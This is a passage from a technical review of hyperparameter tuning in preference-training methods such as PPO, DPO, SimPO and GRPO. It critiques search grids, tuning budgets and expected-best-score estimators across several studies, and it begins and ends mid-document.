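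| DPO | 0.611 | – | – | – |
| Iterative DPO | 0.678 | 34.2% | 9.3% | 3.7% |

The dialogue column shows scores for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of preferences about helpful and harmless replies. The scores come from a reward model that was not used in training, so it serves as a gold reward. The other columns show results for a 34-billion-parameter model on APPS, a set of programming problems, with five attempts per problem. Tests check the code, so this is RLVR-type evidence. Iterative DPO trains on answers the model itself generated.

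On the programming problems, the settings determine whether PPO or iterative DPO ranks higher. Baseline PPO solved 18.0% of the introductory problems, far fewer than iterative DPO. Advantage normalisation alone raised this to 38.1%, ahead of iterative DPO, and all three changes raised it to 44.4%. On dialogue, baseline PPO was already well ahead of DPO, and the three changes together added only 0.012. The evidence for large gains therefore comes from checked rewards, and one dialogue dataset gives little reason to expect gains of that size with learned rewards.

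The search for DPO was much narrower, so this is close to a comparison of tuned PPO with default DPO. Xu and colleagues fixed DPO's $\beta$ at 0.1 and its learning rate at 10⁻⁶, and reported the best result over several batch sizes. In an additional dialogue experiment, DPO scored between 0.597 and 0.611 for $\beta$ from 0.05 to 0.2, so a better $\beta$ is unlikely to close its gap of 0.107 with PPO. PPO was more sensitive to $\beta$, and dropped from 0.718 to 0.629 when $\beta$ rose from 0.1 to 0.2. Xu and colleagues don't describe a search over DPO's learning rate, the setting at issue in the 2023 dispute.

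DPO's results also depended on the starting model and the training pairs, which lists of hyperparameters usually leave out and a search over $\beta$ and the learning rate would not vary. On a safety dataset, DPO produced safe answers 55.4% of the time. Starting from a model already fine-tuned on safe answers from that dataset raised this to 71.8%, and removing the pairs in which both answers were unsafe raised it to 80.8%. PPO reached 99.5% without either change.

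Xu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect a difference between DPO and PPO that tuning doesn't remove. Suppose the reference model gives answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ half the time each and never gives $y_3$, and the only preference pair puts $y_1$ above $y_2$. DPO's loss depends on the ratio of the probabilities of $y_2$ and $y_1$, so it reaches its minimum whenever $y_2$ has probability zero. A policy that gives $y_1$ 10% of the time and $y_3$ 90% of the time therefore has the same loss as one that always gives $y_1$. PPO can't arrive at the first policy, because any probability on $y_3$ would make the KL penalty infinite.

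This proves that such a policy minimises DPO's loss, but not that training would reach it. In a small simulation, DPO did raise the probability of one answer missing from the preference data, from 0.11 to 0.23. A real reference model gives every answer some probability, so PPO's protection is finite and depends on $\beta$. The argument makes a real advantage for PPO plausible but doesn't establish its size.

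PPO's advantage over DPO on dialogue is less clear in the direct comparison than in the rewards. GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer on 42 of 100 prompts and DPO's on 30, with 28 ties. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven among the 72 prompts that weren't ties would occur about one time in five. Human raters also preferred PPO's answers more often, by 45% to 29%.

### The same 27-point grid for PPO and DPO

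Spangher and colleagues ran separate searches for seventeen algorithms and found that DPO performed best. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model on TL;DR summaries and on HH-RLHF, trying three values of each of three hyperparameters, for 27 configurations per algorithm. The learning rates were 10⁻⁷, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ and the KL weights were 0.05, 0.1 and 0.3 for every algorithm. The third hyperparameter was specific to the algorithm, and the researchers settled the choices after talking to the methods' inventors. They report more than 3,500 runs and 30,000 TPU hours in total.

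PPO's win rate against the SFT model was 54% to 59% across the two tasks and two judge models, and DPO's was 62% to 69%. With the larger judge, DPO led PPO by 11 points on TL;DR and 10 on HH-RLHF. Each lead was a little over two standard errors with 200 prompts.

For PPO, the algorithm-specific hyperparameter was the temperature at which the policy samples its answers, with values of 1, 1.5 and 2. The grid included none of the three changes that helped PPO in the work of Xu and colleagues, which concern batch size, advantage normalisation and updates to the reference model. Spangher and colleagues don't report PPO's batch size, whether they normalised advantages or whether they updated the reference model during training. Leaving these out of the search did no harm if their code already used good settings, but otherwise the settings held PPO back in all 27 trials.

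That can't be the whole explanation, because on HH-RLHF, which both teams used, Xu and colleagues' PPO beat DPO before they made any of the changes. Another difference is that Spangher and colleagues' DPO was online and collected new preferences during training. In Xu and colleagues' dialogue experiment, moving from ordinary to iterative DPO closed more than 60% of the gap to PPO. So "DPO" refers to different methods in the two studies, and the online version should be the stronger one.

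The best values in a grid can also depend on settings that weren't searched. Xu and colleagues trained PPO's policy with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and batches of 512. In the 27-point grid, PPO's best learning rates were ten to a hundred times lower, at 10⁻⁷ on two tasks and 10⁻⁶ on the third. Small batches may explain the difference, because noisier updates usually need smaller steps, but this is a guess because the grid's batch size wasn't published. The 54% to 59% figures are reasonable evidence of what PPO achieves on a small model with 27 trials over common settings, but weak evidence of its best performance.

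### When the best value is the lowest one tried

Spangher and colleagues list the winning settings for sixteen algorithms on three tasks (they trained on TL;DR twice, with different rewards). Of the 48 winning learning rates, 33 are 10⁻⁷, the lowest value in the grid. Six are 10⁻⁶ and none is 10⁻⁵. The other nine are 5 × 10⁻⁷, which isn't in the stated grid. The number of runs doesn't match the grid either, because seventeen algorithms with 27 configurations on three tasks would need only 1,377 runs.

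Suppose a method's score rises to a single peak and then falls as the learning rate grows. If the middle of three tested learning rates scores best, the peak lies between the other two. If the lowest scores best, the peak could be anywhere below the middle one, including far below the tested range. Ignoring noise, a best score at either edge of the range is therefore only a lower bound on what the method could reach.

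Some winners would fall at an edge by chance, since two of the three values in such a grid are edges. If the learning rate made no difference, about 16 of the 48 winners would be at the lowest value, or fewer if every algorithm was also tested at 5 × 10⁻⁷. The actual count is about twice 16, so the tendency for low learning rates to win looks real.

Seventeen of the winning configurations have a KL weight of 0.05, sixteen have 0.1 and fifteen have 0.3. Spangher and colleagues describe the best values as tending towards the low end, but this is close to the even split that noise alone would produce. The weight may still matter for particular algorithms, since the best value for actor-critic was 0.05 on every task. Even so, the grid used two thirds of its trials on extra values of a setting with no clear overall effect, and tested no learning rates below 10⁻⁷.

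The best learning rate was at the low end of the searched range on all three tasks for DPO and on two for PPO. Both methods might improve at 10⁻⁸, and the results don't show which would improve more. The usual remedy is to extend the range in that direction until the best value has a worse one on each side. Adding 10⁻⁸ would have taken nine more trials per algorithm and task, the same number that were run at 10⁻⁵, which was never the best value.

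A very low learning rate can also keep a policy close to the SFT model it is compared against. An unchanged policy should win about 50% against its own starting point, so PPO's 54% may partly reflect a policy that barely changed. DQN, an older algorithm that learns the value of each action, won only 35% and 42% with the larger judge, so leaving the SFT model untouched would have beaten DQN's selected configuration. Part of the reason may be that the researchers filtered runs by reward and by word overlap with reference summaries before computing win rates. They warn that some policies collapsed into repetitive output and still earned high rewards.

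The best values of $\beta$ for DPO were 0, 0 and 0.5, which were also at the edges of the search over 0, 0.1 and 0.5. With $\beta = 0$, the standard DPO loss is $\log 2$ for every pair whatever the policy does, so a reader who copied that value into a standard implementation would get no training. The paper's DPO policies clearly did learn, so $\beta$ must have a different role in its code.

### Twenty DPO variants at identical settings

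Li took the identical-settings approach with oxRL, a framework in which all algorithms share the same data pipeline, optimiser and evaluation code, and only the loss changes. This removes a source of error, because two teams' versions of PPO can differ in dozens of details. One experiment trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with DPO and nineteen variants, using five seeds for each, and tested the results on grade-school maths problems. Performance on these problems, which have checkable answers, may not predict human preference.

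No variant was significantly better than DPO, which averaged 49.8%. ORPO, which combines the preference loss with ordinary fine-tuning, had the highest average at 53.9%, but its p-value of 0.013 was above the 0.0026 threshold that Li used to correct for nineteen comparisons. SimPO was significantly worse, at 38.2%.

Li concludes that changing the loss is worth about 1 point and that practitioners can safely use plain DPO. The experiment is too small to show this. Li claims 80% power to detect a gain of 1 point, but DPO's standard deviation was 2.3 points. If a variant is as noisy as DPO, a t-test with five seeds per method and the corrected significance threshold reaches 80% power only for a true gain of nearly 8 points, so ORPO's 4-point lead could well be real. Li also reports that for twelve of the variants all five seeds ended with byte-identical losses, so it is unclear how independent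 the runs were.

Li writes that each variant used its published defaults, but the appendix lists $\beta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$ for SimPO. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024), which introduced the method, recommends a $\beta$ between 2.0 and 2.5. Li's settings give a margin of $\gamma/\beta = 5$ nats (natural-log units) per token, which requires the preferred answer's tokens to be, on average, about 150 times as probable as the rejected answer's. With $\beta = 2$ and the same $\gamma$, the margin would be 0.25 nats and the required ratio 1.28.

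A $\beta$ of 0.1 is normal for DPO because DPO adds up log-probabilities over the whole answer, whereas SimPO divides the sum by the answer's length. At $\beta = 0.1$, IPO's squared loss is smallest when the gap is $1/(2\beta) = 5$ nats across the whole answer. SimPO's margin is also 5 nats, but per token, so it amounts to 500 nats for answers of 100 tokens.

The effect on training follows from SimPO's gradient. If $d$ is the current gap in average log-probability between the preferred answer and the rejected one, the loss weights each pair by

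$$\sigma(\gamma - \beta d)$$

With $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, the weight falls from 0.62 at $d = 0$ to 0.18 at $d = 1$, so training concentrates on pairs that the policy still ranks incorrectly. With $\beta = 0.1$, it falls only from 0.62 to 0.60, so training keeps widening the margin on pairs that the policy already ranks correctly by a lot. SimPO has no reference model to limit how wide the margin gets.

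This could explain SimPO's poor score on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, but it is an inference, since Li reports no SimPO run at the recommended $\beta$. SimPO also ranked first on the 7-billion-parameter model with the same settings, so they don't lead to a poor score at every model size. Testing the explanation would take little compute. Li rejected tuning each variant because of the number of combinations, but a SimPO run on the smaller model took only 14 minutes on one GPU. If each run used as much GPU time as Li's average variant run, training all twenty methods in twelve configurations each would take about 72 GPU-hours, less than a third of the 235 GPU-hours that the whole study used.

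### Rankings that change with model size

Li's other main finding is that the ranking inverts between 3 and 7 billion parameters. The study scored answers both strictly, by requiring a set format, and flexibly, by extracting the number from whatever the model wrote:

| Method | 3B, strict | 3B, flexible | 7B, strict | 7B, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | **18.4** | **44.3** | 76.4 | 80.3 |
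| KTO | 15.3 | – | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| DPO | 14.4 | 42.9 | 83.9 | **85.0** |
| IPO | – | – | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| SimPO | 6.9 | 40.6 | **85.8** | 81.0 |

KTO is a DPO variant that learns from answers marked good or bad, without pairing them. On strict scores, the order of the methods reverses completely. With flexible scoring, supervised fine-tuning still falls from first to last, but DPO leads and SimPO reaches only fourth of five. SimPO's rise to the top therefore depends on how well it taught the larger model to format its answers. Format also dominates the 3-billion-parameter results. Before training, the model scored 10.7% with strict scoring and 62.9% with flexible scoring, and every method in the table with a 3B score lowered its flexible score.

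The results in the 7-billion-parameter column effectively come from a single run per method. Li lists two seeds, but the data-loading bug made them identical, and only the smaller models were rerun after the fix. SimPO's 2-point strict lead over DPO is no larger than the standard deviation across DPO seeds on the 3-billion-parameter model.

Li trained all the weights of the smaller models but used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, for the largest. The learning rate was 10⁻⁶ in both cases. LoRA made little difference in a check at 3 billion parameters, which supports Li's view that size causes the inversion. But that check used the same learning rate, and the best rate may change with size, so a method can drop in the ranking because the shared rate suits it less well on a larger model.

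The comparison of online methods is also mismatched in training length. At 1.5 billion parameters, the scores of two GRPO variants, GSPO and CISPO, come from checkpoints after the first of three passes through the training data. Their deficits against the leading variant's 58.0% (39.6% for GSPO and 5.2% for CISPO) therefore reflect both the algorithm and the shorter training.

### SimPO's search grid and its reuse

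Meng and colleagues argue that earlier research probably underestimated the importance of tuning and so reported weak baselines. They found that the learning rate greatly affects the results and that its best value varies between methods, which is direct evidence against using the same one for all of them. In their own comparison, they searched four learning rates, from 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶, separately for each method, along with the method's own hyperparameters. After a preliminary search, they used the same batch size and number of passes through the data for every method.

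The searches differed in size. For SimPO they tried two values of $\beta$ and six of $\gamma$, which with four learning rates makes 48 configurations if they ran the full grid. DPO had three values of $\beta$ and so 12 configurations. The table sets the size of each grid against the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 questions with GPT-4 Turbo as judge and a correction for answer length:

| Method | Configurations in a full grid | Mistral 7B, base | Llama 3 8B, instruct |
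|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 12 | 15.1% | 40.3% |
| R-DPO | 48 | 17.4% | 41.1% |
| SLiC-HF | 64 | 10.9% | 26.9% |
| SimPO | 48 | **21.5%** | **44.7%** |

SimPO had four times as many configurations as DPO, but it also beat R-DPO, a version of DPO with a length penalty, by about 4 points on each model, and R-DPO had as many configurations as SimPO. SLiC-HF, which combines a ranking loss with ordinary fine-tuning, had the largest grid and did worst. The number of trials therefore doesn't explain much of SimPO's lead. The sampling temperature for one of the four set-ups was also tuned on DPO and then used for every method, which if anything favoured DPO.

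The ranges are harder to defend. SimPO's grid had only two values of $\beta$, 2.0 and 2.5, so the best value was always at an edge. On the Mistral base model, the best $\gamma$ was 1.6, the highest tried, and the best learning rate was the lowest tried. On the instruct version of Mistral, the best $\gamma$ was 0.3, the lowest tried. Meng and colleagues say in a footnote that a large $\beta$, such as 10, did better in some settings, including the instruct version of Llama 3, although they list 2.5 for that model. SimPO's published scores may therefore be below its best. DPO's range stopped at $\beta = 0.1$, although Rafailov and colleagues had used 0.5 on TL;DR.

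In the SimPO grid, $\gamma/\beta$ ranges from 0.12 to 0.8. Li's value of 5 is more than six times that maximum, so it is much further from SimPO's recommended settings than any configuration in the grid.

Later papers, including *Pre-DPO* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2025), have adopted this approach. *Pre-DPO* trains a model with DPO or SimPO, then uses the result as the reference model for a fresh DPO run from the original starting point. Pan, Shen and colleagues first fix the learning rate and search for the best $\beta$ or $\gamma$, then keep that value and search for the best learning rate. With three values of $\beta$ and four learning rates, this takes 7 runs instead of 12, or 6 if the second stage reuses the matching run from the first.

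The saving has a cost when the settings interact. Take these invented win rates:

| | Learning rate 3 × 10⁻⁷ | Learning rate 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 0.01$ | **66** | 58 |
| $\beta = 0.1$ | 61 | 62 |

A team that starts at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ picks $\beta = 0.1$, finds that this $\beta$ does slightly worse at the lower learning rate, and stops at 62. A team that starts at 3 × 10⁻⁷ reaches 66. Two methods can therefore be compared unfairly even with equally large two-stage searches, if the starting learning rate happens to suit one of them. Pan and colleagues report average gains of about 2.5 points on two benchmarks from their second round of training. They say they searched hyperparameters for all their preference optimisation experiments, which would give the two-round method one more search than its baseline.

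A paper that reuses another paper's grid also inherits its limits. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* uses the same pair of SimPO settings that Meng and colleagues chose for the Mistral base model. In both cases $\gamma$ is at the highest value in the original grid, so neither result shows whether a larger $\gamma$ would have done better.

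## How the size of the tuning budget changes the winner

Even when the search range is sensible, which of two methods scores higher can depend on the number of trials. A published best score comes from a single budget, so it can't show what a reader with a smaller budget should expect. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) proposed reporting the expected score for every budget up to the one a team used.

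### The expected best score

Suppose a team picks $n$ configurations at random, trains each of them once and keeps the highest score. A second team doing the same would pick other configurations and end up with a different score. The expected best score is the average over all such searches:

$$\theta_n = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(V_1, \dots, V_n)\big]$$

where $V_i$ is the score of trial $i$. Estimating it takes no extra training. A team that has run $B$ trials can sort their scores from lowest, $X_{(1)}$, to highest, $X_{(B)}$, and treat each as equally likely to come up in a new trial. All $n$ new trials then score $X_{(i)}$ or less with probability $(i/B)^n$. Subtracting the same probability for the next score down gives the chance that $X_{(i)}$ is the best of the $n$, so the estimate is

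$$\hat\theta_n = \sum_{i=1}^{B} X_{(i)}\left[\left(\frac{i}{B}\right)^n - \left(\frac{i-1}{B}\right)^n\right]$$

Two invented methods, A and B, have four configurations each. Method A's configurations score 40, 45, 50 and 70, and method B's score 60, 61, 62 and 63. With four trials, the weights on the sorted scores are 1/256, 15/256, 65/256 and 175/256.

| Trials | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
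| 1 | 51.3 | **61.5** |
| 2 | 57.2 | **62.1** |
| 3 | 60.9 | **62.4** |
| 4 | **63.3** | 62.6 |

Method B leads by 10 points after one trial and is behind after four. With more trials A approaches 70 and B approaches 63.

Dodge and colleagues found such reversals in real searches. They ran 50 random trials each of logistic regression and a convolutional neural network to classify film reviews. Logistic regression had the higher expected score with budgets of up to about 10 trials, and the neural network did better with larger ones. They also retuned four models from a paper on textual entailment (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). Matching the published scores took about 2 trials for the simplest baseline and 20 for the method the paper had introduced, which suggests that the baseline got less tuning. These were small classifiers, so the budget at which their ranking changed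 can't be applied to PPO or DPO, but the arithmetic is the same for any score.

The estimate assumes that the trials are independent random draws from one search space. Grids, which most RLHF comparisons use, violate this assumption, and so do adaptive searches, where each choice depends on earlier results. Lucky runs also inflate the curve. A team can remove the part of this inflation that comes from lucky test questions by ranking the trials on one set of questions and applying the weights to their scores on another.

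Readers can compute the curve only if a paper publishes all its trial scores. Dodge and colleagues checked fifty papers from a 2018 language-processing conference and found that 74% gave at least some of the best settings, but only 10% gave the number of trials and 8% the search ranges. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) is more open, listing all twelve configurations from its sensitivity test, six for each of two DPO variants. It explicitly does not use them to pick a winner.

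### How far to trust the curve

Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that the estimate is too low on average for any budget above one trial, unless all the scores are the same. The formula lets the $n$ imagined trials repeat a score, so they can miss the highest one even when $n = B$. Tang and colleagues instead average the best score over all subsets of $n$ different trials:

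$$\hat\theta_n^{\,U} = \sum_{i=n}^{B} X_{(i)}\,\binom{i-1}{n-1}\bigg/\binom{B}{n}$$

In the example, three of the four possible sets of three A trials include the 70, and the fourth has a best score of 50. The average best score is therefore 65.0 for A, against 62.8 for B. So A leads at three trials, whereas the first formula put B ahead.

Either formula can be right, depending on how the configurations are chosen. If someone picks randomly from these four configurations and may pick the same one twice, the first formula is exact. If they try the four in random order without repeats, as one might with a grid, the second is exact. If the four are a random sample from a much larger space, only the second is right on average.

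Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, replied that the unbiased estimate, though right on average, varies more from one search to the next. In their simulation, the original formula had the lowest mean squared error. They also drew samples of 15 to 30 trials from 100 real ones for each of two text classifiers, and the unbiased estimate picked the wrong classifier more often. They used $n = B$, where the unbiased estimate is simply the highest observed score, so the test shows that comparing best scores, as most papers do, misleads more often than comparing the smoothed estimates.

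With few trials, both formulas can be badly wrong. Lourie, Cho and He (2023), in *Show Your Work with Confidence*, compared two text classifiers using 25 random trials each. On one sample, the second classifier overtook the first after 20 trials under the original formula and after 13 under the unbiased formula. On another sample, it never did. Resampling the trials to get an error margin (the bootstrap) doesn't solve this, because the true maximum is usually missing from the sample. Tang and colleagues found that nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only about 70% of the time at a budget of 20.

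Lourie and colleagues constructed bands that do contain the whole curve with the stated probability. They recommend the median best score over the mean. If $F(y)$ is the share of configurations that score $y$ or less, the median for $n$ trials is the score at which $F(y)^n = 1/2$, so

$$F(y) = 2^{-1/n}$$

One trial gives the 50th percentile of the configurations, two give the 71st, three the 79th and five the 87th. An 80% confidence band for the first $k$ trials takes about $6.25k$ runs, so a claim about budgets of up to ten trials needs about 63 runs per method. The 27 trials in Spangher and colleagues' grid would support claims about budgets of up to four trials, but only if they had been random. *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima* (2025) offers a formula for extrapolating the curve beyond the trials a team has run. The formula worked for pretraining, supervised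 fine-tuning and image classification, but whether it holds for RLHF is an open question.

### DPO, LN-DPO and SimPO on Phi-3 Medium

The best evidence on tuning budgets in preference training comes from Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*. They object to the habit of comparing a tuned new method with a baseline left at its default settings, and ask which method a user with a fixed search budget should choose.

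They fine-tuned Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium model and then trained it on safety preferences with DPO, SimPO and their own LN-DPO, which divides DPO's log-probability ratios by answer length. They took the training pairs from the SafeRLHF dataset but the test prompts from HH-RLHF, because a released model also receives prompts unlike its training data. The OpenAssistant reward model provided the gold reward.

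The researchers tried five values of $\beta$ for DPO, from 0.01 to 0.5, and six for LN-DPO, from 1.0 to 3.5. They tried 24 combinations for SimPO, using four values of $\beta$ (1.0 to 2.5) and six of $\gamma$ (0.5 to 1.6). They crossed all of these with several learning rates and with one or three passes through the data. The experiments took roughly 86,000 GPU-hours, or two weeks on all 256 GPUs of their cluster.

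At their best, the three methods were close:

| Measure | DPO | LN-DPO, relative to DPO | SimPO, relative to DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean gold reward | 1.6 | +0.3% | +2.7% |
| Win rate against the dataset's preferred answers | 77.1% | +0.8% | +3.1% |
| Win rate against the SFT model | 60.7% | +2.1% | +5.0% |
| Answer length in tokens | 119.8 | −15.9% | −22.9% |
| KL distance from the SFT model | 55.0 | −26.0% | −20.7% |

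These differences are relative, so SimPO's 5.0% is a gain of about 3 points over DPO's 60.7%. SimPO's small lead could be partly due to its having almost five times as many hyperparameter combinations.

Ahrabian and colleagues then compared the configurations at the 75th percentile of each method, which is fairer because a larger grid raises the expected maximum but doesn't systematically raise the 75th percentile. DPO's best policy beat SimPO's best on 47.5% of prompts, and its 75th-percentile policy beat SimPO's on 44.3%. By the median formula above, a user typically reaches the 75th percentile after two or three random trials. A short search therefore hurts DPO more than SimPO, which counts against the claim by Rafailov and colleagues that DPO needs almost no tuning.

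Ahrabian and colleagues call DPO's drop sharp, but 3.2 points is not much, and they don't mention repeating the runs with other seeds, so it's unclear how much of the drop is noise. The study covers one model, one pair of datasets and one judge. They acknowledge that better reward models had since come out, and say they kept the older, smaller one because they had so many runs to score. They also chose the starting SFT checkpoint by its score on the test set. This doesn't obviously favour any of the three methods, since all of them started from a checkpoint chosen this way, but it means the test set was no longer fully held out. Their conclusion doesn't look self-serving, since they recommend trying SimPO first rather than their own LN-DPO.

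### How the search range shapes the curve

The estimator takes the search space as given, and a different space produces a different curve. Suppose the team testing method A already knows that the settings scoring 40 and 45 are poor and leaves them out. Or suppose it knows less than before and includes four further settings that each score 30. Method B's search stays the same:

| Scores in A's search space | A after one trial | A after two trials | A after four trials | Trials A needs to overtake B |
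|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 70 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 68.8 | 2 |
| 40, 45, 50, 70 | 51.3 | 57.2 | 63.3 | 4 |
| 30 (four times), 40, 45, 50, 70 | 40.6 | 47.4 | 55.3 | 9 |

The algorithm is identical in all three rows, and so is its best score.

Ahrabian and colleagues' result is open to this objection. Their largest $\beta$ for DPO was 50 times the smallest, while SimPO's $\beta$ varied by a factor of 2.5 and its $\gamma$ by a factor of 3.2. The wider range should give more variable results. They found that DPO did better at lower values of $\beta$ and recommend 0.05, and they report that many DPO runs failed to improve on the SFT model. If those were mostly the runs at 0.3 and 0.5, dropping these two values would raise DPO's 75th percentile, perhaps enough to close the gap. Varying $\beta$ by the same factor for both methods wouldn't necessarily be fair either, because $\beta$ has a different role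 in each loss. They say they widened the ranges until performance levelled off or became extremely variable, which is a reasonable rule, but it means they set the ranges after seeing results.

Lourie and colleagues accept that "fair comparisons need fair search spaces" and chose theirs by intuition and experience, which is probably unavoidable. A team can still fix its search ranges before the first trial, publish them, and check whether the ranking of methods stays the same without the outermost values.

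The number of configurations also multiplies when a new method adds a setting to an old one. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Improved Preference Optimization Pipeline*, added a penalty to SimPO that applies when the average negative log-probability per token of the preferred answer exceeds a limit $\delta$. They searched eight learning rates for every method. With three values of $\beta$ and two of $\gamma$, SimPO had 48 configurations, and five values of $\delta$ gave the new version 240. On a Llama model, the new version won 85.90% of comparisons and SimPO won 85.32%. If all the configurations were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point, the larger search alone would produce a lead of about 0.6 points on average.

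The larger grid also seems to include several near-copies of the smaller one. SimPO ended with an average of 2.47 on the quantity that $\delta$ limits, so at $\delta = 4$, 6 or 8 the penalty would rarely apply and the new method would be nearly the same as SimPO. Chen and colleagues say the penalty doesn't significantly improve the scores, and they don't base their case on the 0.6 points. They claim that the penalty reaches the same level with a smaller loss of probability on the preferred answers.

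### Hidden tuning in inherited defaults

A default value is usually the result of somebody else's search. If the inventors of method A publish the setting that scored 70, the next team can get 70 with one trial and will report a budget of one trial. Dodge and colleagues saw no way to measure how much past experience has narrowed the search for a popular method, and doubted that any simple rule could make comparisons with such a method fair.

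*Toward Preference-aligned Large Language Models via Residual-based Model Steering* (2025) uses baseline settings that come from several earlier searches instead of running its own. For DPO it uses the original paper's $\beta$ of 0.1 on small and medium datasets, and 0.2 on larger ones, following guidance from Nvidia. For SimPO it uses $\beta = 2.0$ and $\gamma = 1.0$, a ratio that earlier work had found to do well. A new method without such a history needs more trials to reach the same level of tuning, so counting only the trials in the paper favours the older methods.

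Inherited hyperparameter values can also hurt a baseline. *GAW-PO* (2026), which introduces a version of DPO that weights individual tokens, tested seven values of $\beta$ and averaged three runs over 11 benchmarks. Ordinary DPO did best near 0.02, so a comparison at the usual default of 0.1 would have understated its performance. DPO deteriorated quickly below 0.02, while the new method kept improving as $\beta$ fell, which the paper presents as greater robustness. However, both methods used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, which is high for DPO, and DPO might tolerate a smaller $\beta$ at a lower rate.

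Defaults are most dangerous when researchers reuse one algorithm's settings for another. GRPO normally clips the probability ratio of each token at 0.2. GSPO, a variant that clips one ratio for the whole answer, needs a value of about 3 × 10⁻⁴, according to Verma. With GRPO's 0.2, its training breaks down numerically at once. In a comparison with identical settings, this would have looked like a failure of GSPO.

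Even GRPO's own clipping value of 0.2 is disputed. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) traces it to a theory of importance sampling and argues that this theory doesn't explain why GRPO works. It reports that a wider range improves training and that this isn't just the effect of a higher learning rate. *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization* (2026) doubled the value to 0.4 at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and found larger gradients and a temporary drop in training accuracy, so it kept 0.2 for its baseline. It compared its own method with GRPO at two learning rates, which is more careful than most comparisons, and its method won at both. All the evidence on clipping comes from RLVR. The numerical breakdown should also occur with learned rewards because it arises from the ratio itself, but the best clipping value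 may differ.

### How sensitive the methods are

Chen and colleagues describe preference methods as extremely sensitive to the learning rate, especially DPO, IPO and SimPO, which have no extra term to protect the preferred answers. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026), by contrast, reports only modest differences for DPO across the learning rates and values of $\beta$ tested. But the task was to detect paraphrases, with the correct label as the preferred answer, and DPO started from a model that was already good at this after supervised training. There was probably little left for any setting to change. The best learning rate was again the lowest one tested.

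The evidence on SimPO also conflicts. *Data Diversification Methods In Alignment Enhance Math Performance In LLMs* (2025) agrees with Ahrabian and colleagues: with one way of generating training pairs for maths problems, SimPO gave strong results at every setting tried. *ξ-DPO* (2026) argues that SimPO is highly sensitive to $\beta$. A pair's pull on the policy is proportional to $\beta$ times the weight $\sigma(\gamma - \beta d)$ from SimPO's gradient, where $d$ is the gap between the two answers, as before. With $\gamma = 1.2$, raising $\beta$ from 1.0 to 2.5 multiplies the pull of a misordered pair ($d = -0.5$) by 2.7 and cuts that of a well-separated pair ($d = 2$) to less than a fifth. Whether this helps depends on how many pairs of each kind the dataset contains. The two findings can therefore both be true, and SimPO's robustness on SafeRLHF doesn't guarantee that it will be robust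 on new data.

Some settings matter only when they are far from their best value. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) adds a threshold to GRPO for discarding certain updates. Average accuracy on five maths benchmarks was 45.2% with a threshold of 10⁻¹, 48.0% with 10⁻⁴ and 47.6% with 10⁻⁶. A user who knows only that the threshold should be very small will do nearly as well as one who tunes it. This evidence comes from RLVR, and most RLHF methods have no equivalent setting, but it shows why calling a whole method "sensitive" or "robust" is too crude.

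### Whether robustness is a merit of the method

Ahrabian and colleagues argue that robustness should count because most users can't run a broad search. A method's best performance has little value to users who are unlikely to find the settings that produce it. A robust method is also less likely to fail when the model or the data changes, which is when inherited settings are least reliable.

One objection is that robustness depends on how the inventor writes the hyperparameter. Suppose someone replaces DPO's $\beta$ with $0.1\,u^{0.1}$ and searches over $u$. A 50-fold range of $u$ then changes $\beta$ by a factor of only about 1.5, so the results hardly vary and DPO looks very robust, even though the algorithm hasn't changed. Methods that promise less tuning can also introduce new settings that the user has to choose. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*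 (2026) reviews several such methods, including β-DPO, which adjusts $\beta$ to the quality of the training pairs but adds a data filter with its own setting, and ε-DPO, which adjusts $\beta$ for each pair within a neighbourhood whose size the user chooses. The paper describes SimPER as the only existing method that removes the tuning burden instead of reducing it.

Low sensitivity to hyperparameters isn't always desirable. Users adjust $\beta$ to control how far the policy moves from the reference model, and they lose that control if a method gives the same policy at every $\beta$. A method can also have low sensitivity because it barely changes the SFT model.

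Sensitivity to hyperparameters may also decrease as models grow. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained language models from scratch with random hyperparameters. The share of configurations that came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. For a 95% chance of finding at least one such configuration, a team needs 37 random trials at the smaller size and 10 at the larger. If preference training behaved the same way, robust methods would have a smaller advantage in large models than small experiments suggest. But the study covered pretraining, which has no learned reward to over-optimise, and Chen and colleagues found strong sensitivity in models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

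The expected best score already accounts for robustness. In the first example, B's consistency gives it a 10-point lead with a budget of one trial and no lead with a budget of four. A separate bonus for robustness would count the same advantage twice.

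## Abandoning weak runs before they finish

Early termination lets a team try far more configurations with the same compute, but it handicaps any method that learns slowly at first.

### Successive halving and its relatives

Suppose a team has 27 configurations and a full run takes 810 steps. Training them all to the end takes 21,870 steps. Successive halving trains every configuration briefly, drops the weakest and gives the survivors more time. Despite the name, teams often keep a third at each stage instead of half:

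| Stage | Trials still running | Trained up to step | Additional steps, all trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 30 | 810 |
| 2 | 9 | 90 | 540 |
| 3 | 3 | 270 | 540 |
| 4 | 1 | 810 | 540 |

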